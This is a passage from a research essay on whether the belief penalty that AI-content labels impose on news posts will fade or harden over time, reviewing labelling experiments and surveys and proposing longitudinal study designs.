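It is hard to tell which way the real shares are moving. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that most news agencies don't yet illustrate articles with realistic AI pictures. Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, reviewed 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the disinformation cases involving AI dated from January 2024 to March 2026 (Agência Brasil, 2026). This suggests that AI/false posts have grown rapidly. But fact-checkers choose claims that look suspicious and would rarely examine an honest AI illustration, so their records can't show how quickly AI/true posts have grown.

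Labelling laws could make labelled posts more reliable even if the use of AI doesn't change, because honest publishers are more likely than deceivers to obey them. But readers also have to notice the change, and their distrust of labels may slow this down. If a label makes true stories less believable, careful publishers have a reason to avoid AI pictures, and a larger share of those pictures then comes from careless or dishonest publishers. Readers continue to see labels mainly on unreliable posts, so their doubt remains justified. Höltervennhoff and colleagues advise news outlets to consider whether they should ever relax their rules on AI if the aversion persists.

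### Would readers still object if everything came from AI?

An experiment from before ChatGPT suggests that people may distrust AI content mainly when it appears alongside human-made content. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to read Airbnb hosts' profiles and rate how trustworthy each host seemed on a scale up to 100.

The first of their three studies analysed ratings from 389 people. Half believed that the hosts had written all ten profiles, and the other half that an AI system had. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups.

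In the next study, participants learned that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. Suspicion wasn't randomly assigned, so people may have suspected AI because they already found a host untrustworthy.

The final study removed that problem by assigning people to different conditions. Its 208 participants each rated five profiles that earlier judges had thought were AI-written and five they had thought were human-written. When participants believed that hosts had written all the profiles, the AI-like ones scored slightly higher. When participants saw a labelled mixture, the difference shifted by 4.35 points against the profiles labelled as generated. In the study's regression, trust in these profiles was about 2.4 points lower than in the control group, and trust in profiles labelled "regular"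 was about 2.0 points higher, though the rise was not significant on its own.

Jakesch and colleagues named this pattern the Replicant Effect. It fits the calculation with Bayes' rule, because a label that applies to every host can't help people tell trustworthy hosts from untrustworthy ones. But people who see only one kind of profile may also rate each profile against the others, which would hide a general dislike of AI. Lower trust in a host is also different from lower belief in a factual claim.

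AI labels can lower belief in news even when a study doesn't show readers a mixture of AI and human-made items. Wang and colleagues showed each person one article, and Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person one post, yet the labels lowered perceived accuracy or belief in both cases. These participants knew that plenty of human-made news existed elsewhere, whereas Jakesch and colleagues' first study presented AI as the author of every profile.

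Later findings are mixed. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists studies that found lower trust in chats, online dating and email when people suspected or knew that AI was involved. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, as its title indicates. None of these studies appears to repeat the comparison most relevant here, between a setting where everything comes from AI and one that combines AI and human content. An online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work of Jakesch and colleagues, with a "mixed" outcome. That entry may belong to another study, because the result it quotes concerns accuracy, which the original didn't measure.

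News feeds are unlikely to become entirely AI-generated while people still photograph events. Generic illustrations could become entirely AI-generated much sooner if publishers replace stock pictures of piggy banks and stethoscopes with AI versions. The Replicant Effect therefore gives more reason to expect the penalty to fade for decorative pictures than for realistic pictures of events.

### Readers may stop noticing labels

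People often ignore notices they see all the time, and a label they ignore can't lower their belief. Many readers already miss AI labels. In the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, almost half of those who had seen a labelled AI picture said it wasn't AI-generated.

This was probably not because they had grown tired of labels, since most people had little chance to get used to them. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 77% of respondents got news every day but only 19% saw AI labels every day, according to MediaPost. That may change now that labelling laws apply in the European Union and China.

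A laboratory study shows that labels can attract attention when people look at one picture at a time. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at faces. Each face had the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label. Labelled faces produced a stronger brain response between 200 and 350 milliseconds after they appeared, which the researchers interpret as early attention. People also looked at more points on a labelled face, but for less time at each. Because the study took place in a single session, it can't show whether this response would fade after weeks of scrolling past labels.

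Researchers could get an early indication from existing data. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the group with correct labels saw 24 posts, 12 of them labelled. If the order of the posts was random, a smaller penalty for labelled posts near the end than near the beginning would suggest that readers had begun to ignore the labels. It could also mean that they were tired, so researchers would need to check whether judgements of unlabelled posts changed too.

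If the penalty disappears because readers overlook labels, the benefits of labelling disappear with it.

### Fakes and slop could harden the dislike

A meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, provides the best evidence that attitudes to AI pictures are hardening. It combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), scepticism towards visual misinformation, including deepfakes, has increased over time. Attitudes to AI-generated text have moved in the other direction, with more recent studies reporting that people find it more accurate and credible.

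In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, IPIE scientists Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) attribute the scepticism about pictures to public awareness. They point to "AI slop", cheap AI content made in bulk, which has shown people many obvious errors, such as seven-fingered hands, but text has no such obvious giveaway.

These trends concern how credible people find AI-generated misinformation, so greater scepticism of it is mostly good. It would harm true posts only if people became sceptical of those too, and an experiment by Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues suggests that they might. Participants watched videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made them more inclined to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

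This contrasts with the smaller penalty after Wang and colleagues' introduction, which mentioned the use of AI in news media. The two experiments measured different things, but what people learn about AI may matter as much as how much they learn. Years of reading about deepfakes could affect readers differently from years of seeing AI illustrations in a trusted newspaper.

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that 62% of people across 48 markets were concerned about what is real and fake online, 4 points more than a year earlier. The share rose by at least 4 points in every Western European market. The report mentions deepfakes and AI slop among several causes, along with politically motivated misinformation. Trust in news fell from 40% to 37% over the same period. More worry about fakes could make an AI label more alarming, but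 it could also make readers doubt unlabelled pictures more, which would reduce the difference a label makes.

Researchers can also track hostility by measuring how often people use "AI-generated" as an insult. Dibia collected Amazon reviews in February and March 2026 and found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4% of critical ones. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI but below 6% in each of the other seven categories. Repeating the study could show whether these suspicions have become more common. Some of them may be correct, though, so a rise could reflect more AI-written books as well as more hostility.

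AI pictures may also lose the visible mistakes that people mock. *The Synthetic Media Shift*, an analysis of more than 150,000 posts on the social network X, found that AI-generated visual misinformation has become harder to detect over time. As the mistakes disappear, readers will depend more on labels to know that AI made a picture. A label has little effect on belief when readers can already see that a picture is AI-generated, but it could have a larger effect when they don't suspect it.

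### Why experiments from different years are hard to compare

Comparing published penalties by date is not a reliable way to find a trend, because two experiments by the same team can differ as much as any plausible trend. If such differences were trends, the results of Wittenberg and colleagues would mean that aversion grew by about two-thirds between October and December 2023, and those of Altay and Gilardi would mean that it fell by more than 40% between late summer 2023 and March 2024. Chance and differences in the posts, labels and participants are much more likely explanations.

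A meta-analysis has more data but the same difficulty, because experiments from different years use pictures from different generators, ask about different topics and recruit different people. If newer pictures are more realistic, for example, the IPIE's figures could understate how much more sceptical people have become. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also point out that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and from controlled conditions that may not resemble an ordinary feed. Publication dates add noise too, because they can fall long after the experiments. Gallegos and colleagues ran their experiment on policy messages in July 2024 and published it in 2026, by which time AI and public opinion about it had changed.

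Even a reliable fall in the penalty could have very different causes. The invented percentages below show how many readers believe a true claim beside an AI picture.

| Situation | Without label | With label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Later, if readers accept AI pictures | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Later, if readers overlook most labels | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
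| Later, if readers suspect every picture | 48% | 46% | 2 points |

The penalty falls by the same amount in all three later cases, but belief in labelled true claims recovers only in the first two. In the last, readers have become so suspicious that the label can lower their belief only slightly further. A study that reported only the penalty would not show this difference.

### What would settle the question

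The simplest solution is to repeat one experiment every year with the same question and label but new participants. Half the participants would see labels on AI pictures and half would see none. The experiment should include all four kinds of post, so that researchers can tell a change in how people treat AI pictures from a general change in how much news they believe.

Researchers couldn't reuse all the same posts every year, because true claims become common knowledge. Few people would need to guess whether Lady Gaga appears in *Wednesday* once the season has been broadcast. Researchers could write new claims each year according to fixed rules, repeat some of the previous year's claims so that results can be compared, and show each claim with pictures from both an old generator and a current one. If the penalty changed only for the newer pictures, the likely cause would be a change in the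 technology rather than in the readers.

Such a series would need many participants. If the penalty were 0.2 SD in the first year and later halved, the series would have to detect a change of only 0.1 SD between two estimates that each contain some error. That would take about 3,100 people per group, or 6,300 a year, if everyone rated one post. Fewer people would be needed if each rated several posts.

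Annual surveys would show whether the penalty was fading, but they couldn't easily show why. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to different versions of a news feed for two months. Some would see many AI labels and others few. Within each group, the labelled posts would be mostly true for half the people and mostly false for the other half, and everyone would later learn which claims were true. At the end, all participants would judge the same new posts. The researchers would also ask participants about their attitudes to AI pictures before and after the two months, and whether they had noticed the labels.

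| Possible change | Expected penalty at the end | Other expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity softens dislike | Smaller after many labels, even if the labelled posts were often false | More favourable attitudes to AI pictures |
| The label becomes weaker evidence | Smaller only where labelled posts were mostly true | Higher estimates of how many labelled posts are true |
| Readers stop noticing labels | Smaller after many labels | Fewer people know which pictures came from AI |
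| Bad AI content hardens dislike | Larger where labelled posts were mostly false | Less favourable attitudes to AI pictures |

If the penalty grows after people see many false posts, they may have learned to distrust labelled posts in that feed, or they may have come to dislike AI pictures in general. Testing the same people on an unfamiliar news site would help distinguish these explanations. If they had only learned how reliable labelled posts were in the first feed, much of the extra penalty should disappear once they know that the new site has checked its stories. If they had come to dislike AI pictures in general, the extra penalty should remain.
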